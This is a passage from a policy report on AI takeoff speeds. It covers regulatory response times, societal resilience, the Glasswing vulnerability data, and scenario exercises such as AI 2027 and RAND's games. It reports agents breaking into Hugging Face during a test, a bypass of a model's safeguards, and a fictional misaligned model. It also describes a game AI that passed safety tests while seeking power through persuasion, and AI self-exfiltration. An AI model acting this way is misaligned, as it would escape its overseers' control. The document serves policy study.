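The Commission has moved at a similar pace. OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient. By 9 October, 80 days after OpenAI's disclosure, it had sent formal requests for information, including on whether models run in environments they can't break out of. In early December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc reports that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January, roughly five or six months after the disclosure.

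These delays probably overstate how long officials would take in an emergency. The break-in was over by the time they learned of it, OpenAI had paused some of its training, and the Commission's enforcement powers were only weeks old. A prosecutor who thought people were in immediate danger could ask a court for an emergency order. But the 2026 case was also unusually easy for officials, since OpenAI announced the incident itself and the victim was a company that could describe what had happened. Officials would have much less information if a model were accelerating research inside a company that didn't disclose it.

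Passing a new law takes even longer. The California legislature took almost nine months to pass SB 53, from January to September 2025, after the governor had vetoed an earlier bill on the same models (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act in March 2026, nine months before it takes effect. If a legislature began writing a law at the start of takeoff, passed it as quickly as California did, and set the same delay as New York, the law would take effect after about eighteen months, just as the middle case ended.

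### A government order that worked the same evening

Supporters of regulation can answer that it doesn't have to be this slow. An official with the power to inspect and suspend a model can act at any takeoff speed, if they have enough staff and know what is going on. The American government showed in June how quickly a suspension can work.

On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company disabled both models for every user that night. Unlike the release rules, the order also restricted use inside the company, because it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. American employees could still lawfully use the models for research.

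The government also influenced OpenAI without a formal order. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a wide release by 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because companies have seen what happened to Anthropic. The executive order says it does not authorise a licensing requirement.

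A twelve-day decision would fit into even a three-month takeoff. If inspectors worked inside the company and reported weekly, officials could decide within 19 days of a new development, or about a fifth of that time. The June order cut the response test's preparation time almost to zero. Detection is harder, because inspectors who arrived only after takeoff began could take as long as METR did at Anthropic.

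The June order was also quick because the government did little to justify it. Its letter didn't explain the security concern in any detail. Officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic considered this method narrow and thought it would also work on competitors' models. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that the government relied on verbal evidence and produced no report of an expert evaluation. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process based on technical facts. Its models came back on 1 July, so if the order was a mistake, it lasted less than three weeks.

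LawAI, a legal research institute, wants governments to prepare before the next major incident by requiring incident reports, securing the power to investigate, getting more information about companies' internal use of models, and setting up a response team. These measures would also help governments detect incidents. Whoever had the power to suspend a model would still need to be able to stop it on the computers running it. The European Commission can restrict a model's sale in Europe, but an American company could keep using it for research in the United States.

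### Secrecy and abuse

The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but didn't publish it. According to Conner (2026), in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, outsiders still didn't know in October which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, worries that a president could use such a system to favour one company over another, or to give one political party early access to the best models.

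Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on models, with public disclosure, review by the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Courts and Congress could review a restriction after it takes effect, so these protections needn't delay an emergency order. The protections matter most in a slow takeoff. A ten-year takeoff would include at least two presidential elections, and each new president would inherit whatever powers the last one had used.

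### Rules over ten years

A compute threshold becomes less useful as algorithms improve. If they improve threefold each year, the rate mentioned earlier for MIRI's draft treaty, a model that takes 10^27 operations to train today would take fewer than 10^26 in a little over two years, and neither state's law would cover it. After ten years, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^21. If AI made algorithms improve much faster, the threshold could become outdated within months.

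The leading developers would probably stay above the compute limit, because they keep training larger models. Developers behind them could reach today's dangerous abilities without crossing it. They could use even less compute through distillation, which means training a cheaper model on another model's answers. California's revenue test leaves a different gap because it uses the previous year's revenue. A new company with a powerful model and few customers would have to report incidents but wouldn't have to publish a framework or send quarterly summaries.

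From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but the legislature has to make the changes. New York's regulator can add some reporting requirements itself, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Annual revisions would be quick enough for a slow takeoff, but a three-month takeoff that starts at a random time has a 75% chance of finishing before the next revision.

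Companies also decide what their safety frameworks contain. California requires a developer to follow its framework, but lets the developer change it and wait up to 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. A company could drop an inconvenient safeguard and be a third of the way through the fast case before it had to tell anyone. Over ten years, the public would at least see each change and the company's justification, and legislators could require the safeguards that companies kept dropping.

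Federal measures may not last as long as state laws. President Trump repealed President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI less than fifteen months after it was issued, so it wouldn't have covered the middle case. The next president could repeal Trump's order just as easily.

It is also unclear whether export-control law covers access to a model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether someone who sends a prompt and receives an answer has received an export, since the model's weights never leave the company. Existing rules treat cloud computing as a service outside these controls. The Commerce Department may argue that access amounts to an export because foreign developers can use a model's answers to train their own models (distillation). A company challenged the order in court on 23 June. If the courts reject the government's argument, the government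 may not be able to use export controls, the fastest power any government has used against an AI model, when a takeoff begins.

### Agreeing principles first

UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (30 November 2026), his office announced that he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

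Governments can agree on principles more easily than on inspections or limits, and a shared definition of an incident would help them compare reports. But principles don't give a regulator the power to halt anything. If takeoff began in September 2027 and governments signed the compact at the end of that year, the fast case would already be over. Turning the compact into national law might take another year, which would leave about three months of the middle case. In the slow case, governments would have most of a decade to write the laws, though companies could lobby against them throughout that time.

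## Making society more resilient to AI

Governments could also use the years of a slow takeoff to prepare the rest of society for AI. Some researchers want this to be the main plan, because they expect AI to change the world slowly however fast the technology improves. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and keep functioning.

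### Why institutions might set the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing better AI methods from turning them into products, getting people to use the products, and reorganising work around them. Each step takes time. Factory owners saw little benefit from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because they first had to redesign their factories. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

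Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The health software company Epic built a sepsis detection tool that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious.

Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, because they expect the risks to come mainly from using AI rather than developing it. The plan depends on this assumption, and the events of 2026 count against it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had used them. The feedback loop behind a fast takeoff also runs inside AI companies, which have adopted AI very quickly for their own research, so slow adoption in cautious places like hospitals does not slow it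 down.

Adoption may not be so slow elsewhere either. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is rapidly becoming integral to US critical infrastructure and that operators are adopting it faster than they can guard against the risks. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted slow adoption wherever the stakes were high.

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor rejected the idea of a fast takeoff and saw no need to plan for one. But in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously enough to want early warning of it. However, they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the results. METR's finding that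 Anthropic's progress had doubled was mostly about tasks with clear answers, so both findings could be right.

They still expect people and organisations to determine how fast society changes, and want to help institutions move faster where that would be useful. If clinical trials are delaying new medicines, for example, researchers should look for quicker ways to test drugs.

### What the plan consists of

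Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect safeguards inside a model to stop misuse. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster. They would rather strengthen email filters, browsers and staff training, and prevent biological attacks by restricting access to dangerous materials and equipment. These defences work no matter whose model an attacker uses, and they may also help if a model is misaligned.

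They sort their measures into four groups and call the first three "no regret" policies, meaning policies that would help whatever AI turns out to be like. The last two columns below show how each group fares in the yardstick cases.

| Measures | Examples | Three-month takeoff | Ten-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society in general | Free press, fair labour markets | Too slow to build in time | Time to build, but AI may weaken them meanwhile |
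| Preparing experts and governments | Research on risks, technical staff in government, transparency rules | Useful if already in place | Very useful |
| Specific defences | Early warning systems, whistleblower protection, AI tools for defenders | Useful if already running | Can improve after each incident |
| Spreading AI widely | Open models, competition, several regulators | Hard to reverse if it proves a mistake | Limits concentration of power but spreads dangerous abilities |

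Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the fourth group of measures might make superintelligence harder to control, so they would pursue those measures cautiously and be ready to change course. A fast takeoff would leave little chance to do that, because nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. Plan A would therefore ban the training of new open models. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that keeping AI in a few hands creates single points of failure. They compare this to the 2000s, when computer worms spread easily because so many machines ran Windows.

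A government would also need to know how resilient its country already is. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators of how vulnerable a society is to AI, how well it can cope with harm, and how well it can adapt. A country with a high capacity to adapt but little capacity to cope would do much better in a slow takeoff than in a fast one.

### Software flaws as a test of response speed

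Software security was a good test of resilience in 2026, because AI suddenly became much better at finding flaws while people still had to check and fix most of them. On 7 April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. The May figures below come from Anthropic's dashboard, as quoted in a post on the security site Openwall (2026), and the November figures come from a later version of the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

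| Date | Flaws reported | Patched | Share patched | Still unpatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% | 1,499 |
| 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. The backlog tripled even though the share of flaws patched doubled. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported nothing more, which is longer than the fast and middle cases combined.

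News reports gave a much lower number of fixes. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported 217, a figure from the security company VulnCheck. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that Anthropic's public list marks 217 flaws as "fixed", while 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. Neither figure includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco found and fixed in their own products, so society probably did better than the table suggests.

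Most of the possible flaws never reached a maintainer. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) put the total at over 29,000, of which people had reviewed about 6,000 in six months. At that pace, reviewing the rest would take almost two more years. By November the total had risen to 37,966.

AI also created extra work for software maintainers. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received from Anthropic's scanner. They confirmed six as minor flaws and were still assessing the other nine.

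Attackers have so far made little use of the flaws Anthropic found. VulnCheck knew of attacks using only two of the 442 that had been publicly catalogued, or 0.45%. This is reassuring, because society can tolerate a large backlog of unfixed flaws if attackers ignore nearly all of them. But flaws usually enter the public catalogue once a fix exists, so the figure is weak evidence about the thousands that nobody has fixed.

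Those flaws may not stay secret for long, because attackers with good models could find them too. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found only two of Anthropic's findings marked as duplicates. By November, more than 1,600 were. Some of the increase may be due to Anthropic updating its list in large batches, but the company also says that different people are increasingly finding the same flaws.

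### Where AI shortened the delay

AI has helped most where the people who find a flaw can also fix it. Anthropic says it has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). That is nearly thirty times the number of patches in the table, although those issues may have been much easier to fix.

Checking each flaw before reporting it also helps. Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted project that does this, and maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it has reported. But checking takes time, so the project can't handle anything like Anthropic's volume.

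AI can both find software flaws and write patches for them, but someone still has to check the patches. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet's *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* tested how well two leading models of mid-2026 could patch six serious flaws under various conditions. The models seldom blocked every known attack without breaking something else. Some patches passed the tests but left the underlying problem in place. Newer models may do better.

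Anthropic has responded by giving maintainers less time to fix flaws before it publishes them. From January 2027, they will have 30 days instead of 90 for a serious flaw, and 45 days for other flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the old deadlines were based on the assumptions that people would write the fixes and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw soon. Anthropic will include a patch with its reports where it can.

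The shorter deadline will help if maintainers can meet it, but otherwise attackers will learn about unpatched flaws sooner. Anthropic makes exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as that used in critical infrastructure, where an attack could do the most damage. It has also kept some serious flaws unpublished past the old 90-day deadline and given their maintainers another 30 days.

### In a three-month takeoff

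The old 90-day deadline is about as long as the entire fast case, a three-month takeoff, and the new one takes up a third of it. Society would therefore have to rely mostly on the defences it had on the first day. Backups, limits on what each program can access, and checks on orders for dangerous materials would already be working, but new laws, retraining programmes and replacements for old power-grid equipment would come too late.

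Societies usually become more resilient by learning from shocks they survive. In 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within an hour, probably in part because of automated trading. Regulators then had time to design new curbs, such as circuit breakers that automatically halt trading. In a fast takeoff, several shocks might arrive before anyone has learned from the first.

Defenders would also need good AI of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to favour defence, because defenders can search their own systems for flaws before attackers do. But in a fast takeoff, the best models would be inside AI companies, and a defender whose model was three months old would be using one from before the takeoff began. Glasswing shows that a company can give selected defenders early access to its models, but this would be less useful against a misaligned model newer than any the company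 had shared.

### Losing influence without a sudden event

In a ten-year takeoff, people could build most of these defences and improve them after each incident. But a slow takeoff also leaves time for gradual disempowerment, a danger that never produces an incident. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe it in a 2025 paper of that name.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions can prosper without most people and have less reason to look after them. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, would depend less on its citizens, much as some oil-rich governments do now. Companies that kept human staff would lose to competitors that didn't. People might find it harder to object as AI came to produce more of their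 news and culture.

People could gradually lose influence over important decisions even if every AI system did what its user wanted, so solving alignment in the usual sense wouldn't prevent it. Suppose their influence fell by 10% a year. No single year would look like an emergency, and a safeguard triggered by a 20% fall in one year would never go off, but after ten years only 35% of their influence would be left.

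Some resilience measures, such as a free press and fair labour markets, would help because they give people influence that doesn't depend on a government's goodwill. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they should have made it clearer that resilience is also meant for diffuse risks. They expect companies to keep people in charge because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes, and they think more and more jobs will consist of supervising AI.

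Companies have less commercial reason to keep human supervisors as AI becomes more reliable. Once the supervisors make more mistakes than the AI, a company saves money by removing them. This would happen at some point in any takeoff, however slow, and people would then need laws to stay in charge. Competition, another recommended measure, would stop one company from gaining all the power but would push every company to automate faster.

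An economy run by AI might recover quickly from every shock while most people had no say in it, so defining resilience as continuing to function could hide their lack of influence. Governments would need to track human influence directly, for instance through workers' share of national income or how often officials overrule an AI's recommendation.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider gradual harms like these extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become permanent. Much depends on whether people could still reverse the loss by the time they noticed it.

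In *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, Gabe and Shimi (2026) argue that society can no longer reliably absorb technological shocks, because harmful uses are easier to find than good ones and institutions need time to deal with them. If new shocks keep arriving before institutions have dealt with the old ones, the problems will pile up, and ten years may not be enough for institutions to catch up.

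### Whether resilience is worth having at any speed

The "no regret" label doesn't account for cost. Narayanan and Kapoor don't estimate what their measures would cost, and money spent on a measure that helps in every future could still do more good elsewhere. Some of the measures also create work for people who didn't choose it, such as the volunteers who have to sort through AI-written reports. Helping defenders adopt AI has risks too, because infrastructure operators who adopt it carelessly add to the problem that Pendleton and colleagues describe.

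Defences that society needs anyway are probably the best value. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that critics have long accused governments of spending far too little on preventing pandemics. Better prevention would be worth having even if AI stopped improving.

Superintelligence is a much harder test of resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid it by arguing that AI won't be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. If they are wrong, a superintelligence could search every defence for gaps, of which there would be many. Resilience also relies on people recovering after a failure, which would be impossible if the failure killed them or permanently removed them from power.

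Resilience could still help earlier in takeoff. A misaligned AI of roughly human ability might need to steal money or copy itself to outside computers, and well-defended networks would make both harder. That could give its developer time to notice and shut it down.

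## What scenario exercises show about plans under time pressure

A developer that has time to shut down a misaligned AI still has to decide to do it. Nobody has been through a takeoff, so researchers study such decisions with scenario exercises, which are either written or played as games. In a written scenario, the authors work out what each company and government would do. They can follow a plan through years of events, but they have months to think about each decision. In a game, players take those roles and have to decide before time runs out. This shows how people behave when rushed and confused, but a game usually covers only a few decisions.

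### AI 2027 as a story

AI 2027 is the best-known written scenario. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, through a year-long takeoff in 2027, which puts it between the fast and middle cases. China steals one of OpenBrain's models early in the year, before the company has finished improving its security. In the autumn, OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that its newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the model while the leading Chinese company is about two months behind.

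The story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee keeps using Agent-4 because it fears losing the race, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the committee slows down, shuts Agent-4 off and has the company build models whose reasoning people can read. It can slow down partly because the government gives OpenBrain most of its American competitors' computing power. The endings follow from different decisions at the same point in the same takeoff, so they don't show how one plan would do at different speeds.

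In AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has a shorter lead, with two American competitors only one month behind. The scenario also changes what happens with the misaligned model, so a reader can't tell how much of the difference in outcome comes from the shorter lead.

### How AI 2027 compares with 2025 and 2026

AI 2027 contains unusually specific predictions, and Lifland and Kokotajlo compared those for 2025 with what happened.

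| Subject | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's margin over other top American companies, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall figure of 65% of the predicted pace depends on how the group combined the predictions. A simple average gives 75% and the median is 84%, but seven of the 15 predictions concern compute. The length of coding task that AI can complete was growing at 104% of the predicted pace when measured against one of the group's trajectories, and at 66% when measured against the one on its published graph, which contained an error.

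The scenario's mistake about the lead matters most for safety plans. If a company keeps one month of its lead in reserve and research runs five times faster, a lead of three to nine months gives it 10 to 40 months' worth of safety research during a pause, while a lead of up to two months gives it at most five. A reader who trusted the scenario's lead would have been far too hopeful about a leader that pauses alone.

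Views of the scenario's accuracy had changed again by the end of 2026. In February, the group that wrote it thought AI was speeding up research less than they had predicted, but by November METR's study had convinced members of the group that the speed-up was ahead of the scenario. The leading company in the scenario first withholds a model in early 2027 because of its dangerous abilities. Anthropic did this with Mythos in April 2026. The scenario includes nothing like the June order that made Anthropic withdraw two models.

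This is a good record for a detailed story written in early 2025, but it covers only the period before takeoff. The predictions that matter most for safety plans, such as how a committee would vote when a competitor is two months behind, haven't been tested yet.

### Games that play through a takeoff

The AI Futures Project also runs a tabletop game in which people play governments, AI companies and the AI itself. The scenario drew on about 25 such exercises and comments from over 100 people, according to *AI 2027 — A Teaching Walkthrough*.

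Players tried a similar policy in two versions of the game. The humans won easily in the first, where an unusually worried and competent American government led an international pause, but the AIs won easily in the second, where China was the worried and competent one. The second game began about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to negotiate. China also had nothing to offer an American government and company that were ahead and didn't fear a takeover. Even trading partners such as Brazil wouldn't support its proposal. Kokotajlo thought the Chinese team could have pushed harder for an early deal.

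The companies' safety tests failed in the second game too. They checked for flagrant misbehaviour, and the AI passed because it sought power within certain ethical limits. It also gained much of its influence through persuasion, though one player doubted that real AI would be so persuasive.

These results fit the view that a pause needs American support, but they come from one game of each version. If each game had been equally likely to go either way, this pair of results would still occur a quarter of the time.

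In Intelligence Rising, which has a longer record, teams play the American and Chinese governments and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. In a 2025 article in the journal *Futures*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew on facilitators' experience of running 43 games in four years. Teams often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

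Teams' trouble with agreements supports the concern that a treaty might fail the duration test. But the facilitators were reporting patterns they had noticed, not the results of a controlled comparison. Teams in Intelligence Rising also decide how much to invest in research, so competitive teams tend to produce faster progress. If an agreement collapses in a fast game, the speed may have caused the collapse, or rivalry between the teams may have caused both the speed and the collapse.

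### RAND's crisis games

RAND's "Day After" games put players in a single crisis rather than a whole takeoff. The crisis happens on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations. Girven, who works on the games, says their goal is preparedness rather than prediction.

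In the standard format, 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing the president's top national security advisers. They discuss a crisis and recommend a response. The organisers then advance the scenario, usually making the crisis worse, and the players respond again.

Three reports on the American games cover 20 runs. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a race with China. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers a cyberattack by AI agents that nobody controls. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers games with 119 participants about an AI-designed virus. RAND's European branch, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila adapted the format for senior officials in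 Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), published in July, reports the results.

| Game | Runs | First turn | Second turn | What players wanted to have ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion project to reach AGI within 12 months | An American company says it has reached AGI and asks for government support | A way to check technical claims; a framework for working with AI companies |
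| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A cyberattack of unknown origin kills 26 people in Los Angeles | A week later, the attackers turn out to be AI agents spreading worldwide | Fast attribution; targeted shutdowns; backup systems; a private channel to China |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to get similar weapons | (same crisis) | Early warning of biological threats |
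| European games | 3 | Criminals use a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks | A free competitor appears with equal abilities and few safeguards | Agreed crisis thresholds; independent testing; international arrangements that start quickly |

In Robot Insurgency, the players' first problem was not knowing who had attacked them. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for a possible move against Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help to lock down networks. They thought doing both would be very hard. Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But players didn't know which systems were most at risk, or whether the government could switch off only the dangerous ones. Many of the robots might be foreign-made, so the government would also need companies abroad to cooperate.

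The organisers revealed the attacker after one week of game time, regardless of what the players did. The game therefore shows that officials badly need to identify the attacker, but not whether they would do so within a week. A real investigation could take much longer, and the fast case lasts only about 13 weeks.

The European officials lost time for a different reason. They had not agreed on when a series of AI-enabled attacks became a national crisis, so they debated what they were facing instead of responding. International negotiations were too slow to help. The officials also had to rely on the developer's own account of its model's risks, and because the government had funded that developer, acting against it meant admitting a mistake. When the free competitor appeared in the second turn, their influence over the first company no longer helped much.

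Two Moonshots offers the clearest evidence about competition. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. Players who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Predd and colleagues found that players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had.

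This is the closest any of these games comes to comparing takeoff speeds, but the players brought their own beliefs about speed. Someone who expects a fast takeoff may also trust China less or know more about AI, and either could explain the advice. None of the published exercises appears to have run the same plan at two takeoff speeds.

### Written scenarios at different speeds

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five written scenarios in which AI progresses at different speeds, from a plateau in capabilities to a rapid takeoff driven by self-improving AI. The scenarios also differ in how much a few developers dominate.

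Governments can act too late even when progress is slow. In one ending of the plateau scenario, an American company releases a powerful open-weight model in late 2027 with protections against tampering. A research group breaks the protections by December, and hackers use the unrestricted copies to attack small companies and local governments. The company calls for better cybersecurity worldwide, but few people listen. In 2028 the United States, the European Union and China hurriedly ban the open publication of such large models, but the copies are already circulating. Governments have the warning and time to act earlier, but they lack a reason to restrict a free model that their hospitals and public services find useful.

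The plateau scenario ends in 2029 without superintelligence, so it can't show whether safeguards would last through a slow, ten-year takeoff.

The Centre's method for building scenarios also makes it hard to isolate the effect of speed. It began with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast and whether one developer is a year ahead. These questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The Centre discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten types. Two scenarios can therefore differ in alignment, competition and treaties as well as speed.

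The original list included a very sudden takeoff, from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in under a month. The Centre left it out of the nine because it mainly affected the chance of misalignment. The Centre also left out the possibility that a company would cross a safety threshold without the promised safeguards, partly because nobody knew whether the company would stop.

### What this evidence can support

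These exercises are good at finding missing preparations. If experienced officials don't know who could shut down a fleet of compromised robots, the government probably has a gap in its preparations, even if the scenario is unlikely. Players in all of RAND's games wanted better information about what was happening, which suggests that slow detection is a common weakness. But that response is partly a product of RAND's format, which starts players with alarming, incomplete facts.

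The exercises are much weaker evidence about whether a plan would work. Designers choose the takeoff speed, and that choice can determine the result before anyone plays. A treaty that takes two years to prepare will fail in any game that starts nine months before superintelligence. AI 2027's one-year takeoff was close to Kokotajlo's median estimate in February 2026, while Lifland's median was about two years. A two-year takeoff in the scenario might have given the committee time to vote again.

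Players are also few and unrepresentative. Robot Insurgency had 50 participants across four runs, and only 17 were current or former government officials. In one run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. RAND chose people partly for their interest in AI, so they may have taken the danger more seriously than a real cabinet would. RAND also changed the scenario slightly between runs. Even four identical runs would be too few to judge a plan, since a plan that fails half the time would succeed in all four about 6% of the time.

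Vivid details can also make a scenario seem more likely than it is. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. Forecasters gave a higher probability when the question also included a Russian invasion of Poland, even though two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. The added detail had made the break easier to imagine. The theft, committee and vote in AI 2027 could likewise make its scenario seem more likely to readers.

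*AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, is based on a full-day exercise held with the Canadian government in spring 2025. It urges governments to act immediately on the most challenging scenarios, partly because they are becoming more plausible. They may be, but the case for that has to come from evidence such as METR's measurements, because imagining a scenario in an exercise doesn't show that it is likely.

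### One plan at several speeds

A better test would give many teams the same plan, such as a shared capability limit, and randomly assign each team a takeoff of three months, eighteen months or ten years. Teams would have to infer their speed from the sort of incomplete evidence METR had. Before play began, the organisers would define success as having the safeguard ready before the danger arrived and keeping it in place until the danger had passed.

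The organisers would have to choose carefully how long each team plays. If every team played for six hours, a team in a three-month takeoff would have two hours to think about each month, while a team in a ten-year takeoff would have three minutes, so the slow takeoff would feel far more rushed than the fast one. Giving every team ten minutes per month would avoid this, but the three-month game would then last half an hour and the ten-year game 20 hours.

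The longest game would need several sessions, which could make it more realistic. The organisers could replace the American government's players twice, to represent presidential elections, and see whether the new players kept to an agreement they hadn't made. None of the games described here tests this, though a new government abandoning an agreement is one of the main ways a plan could fail in a slow takeoff.

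Suppose the plan would work for 80% of teams in a slow takeoff and 40% in a fast one. The organisers would need about 23 teams at each speed to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With three speeds and ten players per team, they would need about 700 people. That is a lot, but RAND has already run hundreds of simulations. Computers can generate thousands of futures much more cheaply, but they can't show whether real officials would stick to a plan.

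Smith and colleagues at RAND have proposed a smaller step in this direction, which is to rerun Robot Insurgency with some of the missing preparations in place, such as the ability to identify the attacker quickly. Comparing those runs with the original ones would give some idea of how much each preparation helps. If RAND also changed the interval between turns from a week to a day or a month, it could learn which preparations still help when events move faster and which matter less when officials have more time.

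## Comparing the plans with methods for decisions under deep uncertainty

A scenario exercise covers only a few futures, and nobody knows how likely each takeoff speed is. Planners call it deep uncertainty when people don't know, or can't agree on, the probabilities that an ordinary cost-benefit calculation needs. Armies, oil companies and flood engineers have faced it for decades and have methods that don't depend on a single forecast.

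### Assumption-Based Planning

RAND developed Assumption-Based Planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when past trends had stopped being a good guide. As Dewar, Builder and colleagues explain in *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993), it starts from an existing plan and has five steps:

1. List the assumptions the plan depends on, including those nobody wrote down.
2. Work out which of them could fail in the period the plan covers.
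3. Choose signposts, which are events or measurements that show an assumption is failing.
4. Choose shaping actions, which make the assumption less likely to fail.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning* illustrates the last two steps with a dinner date. Repairing an unreliable car beforehand is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedging action. For an AI company that relies on a twelve-month lead, better security against theft would be a shaping action. Drafting a joint pause with its rivals, in case the lead disappears, would be a hedging action.

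No organisation can take every precaution at once, so Dewar and colleagues ask whether a warning will come before the assumption fails, and whether it will leave enough time to act. If both are true, the precaution can wait. Without a warning, it can wait only if people could take it quickly after the assumption fails. This is close to the response test. The US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 took effect the same evening, so a similar order could wait for a warning. Plan A's monitoring equipment takes one to two years to prepare, so in the fast case engineers would have to start before takeoff.

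To keep the work manageable, Dewar and colleagues normally consider one failed assumption at a time. With eight assumptions, that means eight cases instead of 255 possible combinations (2^8 − 1). This shortcut is risky for AI safety plans, because a fast takeoff could make several assumptions fail at once. Dewar and colleagues allow exceptions for combinations that clearly need special attention, and takeoff speed is a good reason to make one.

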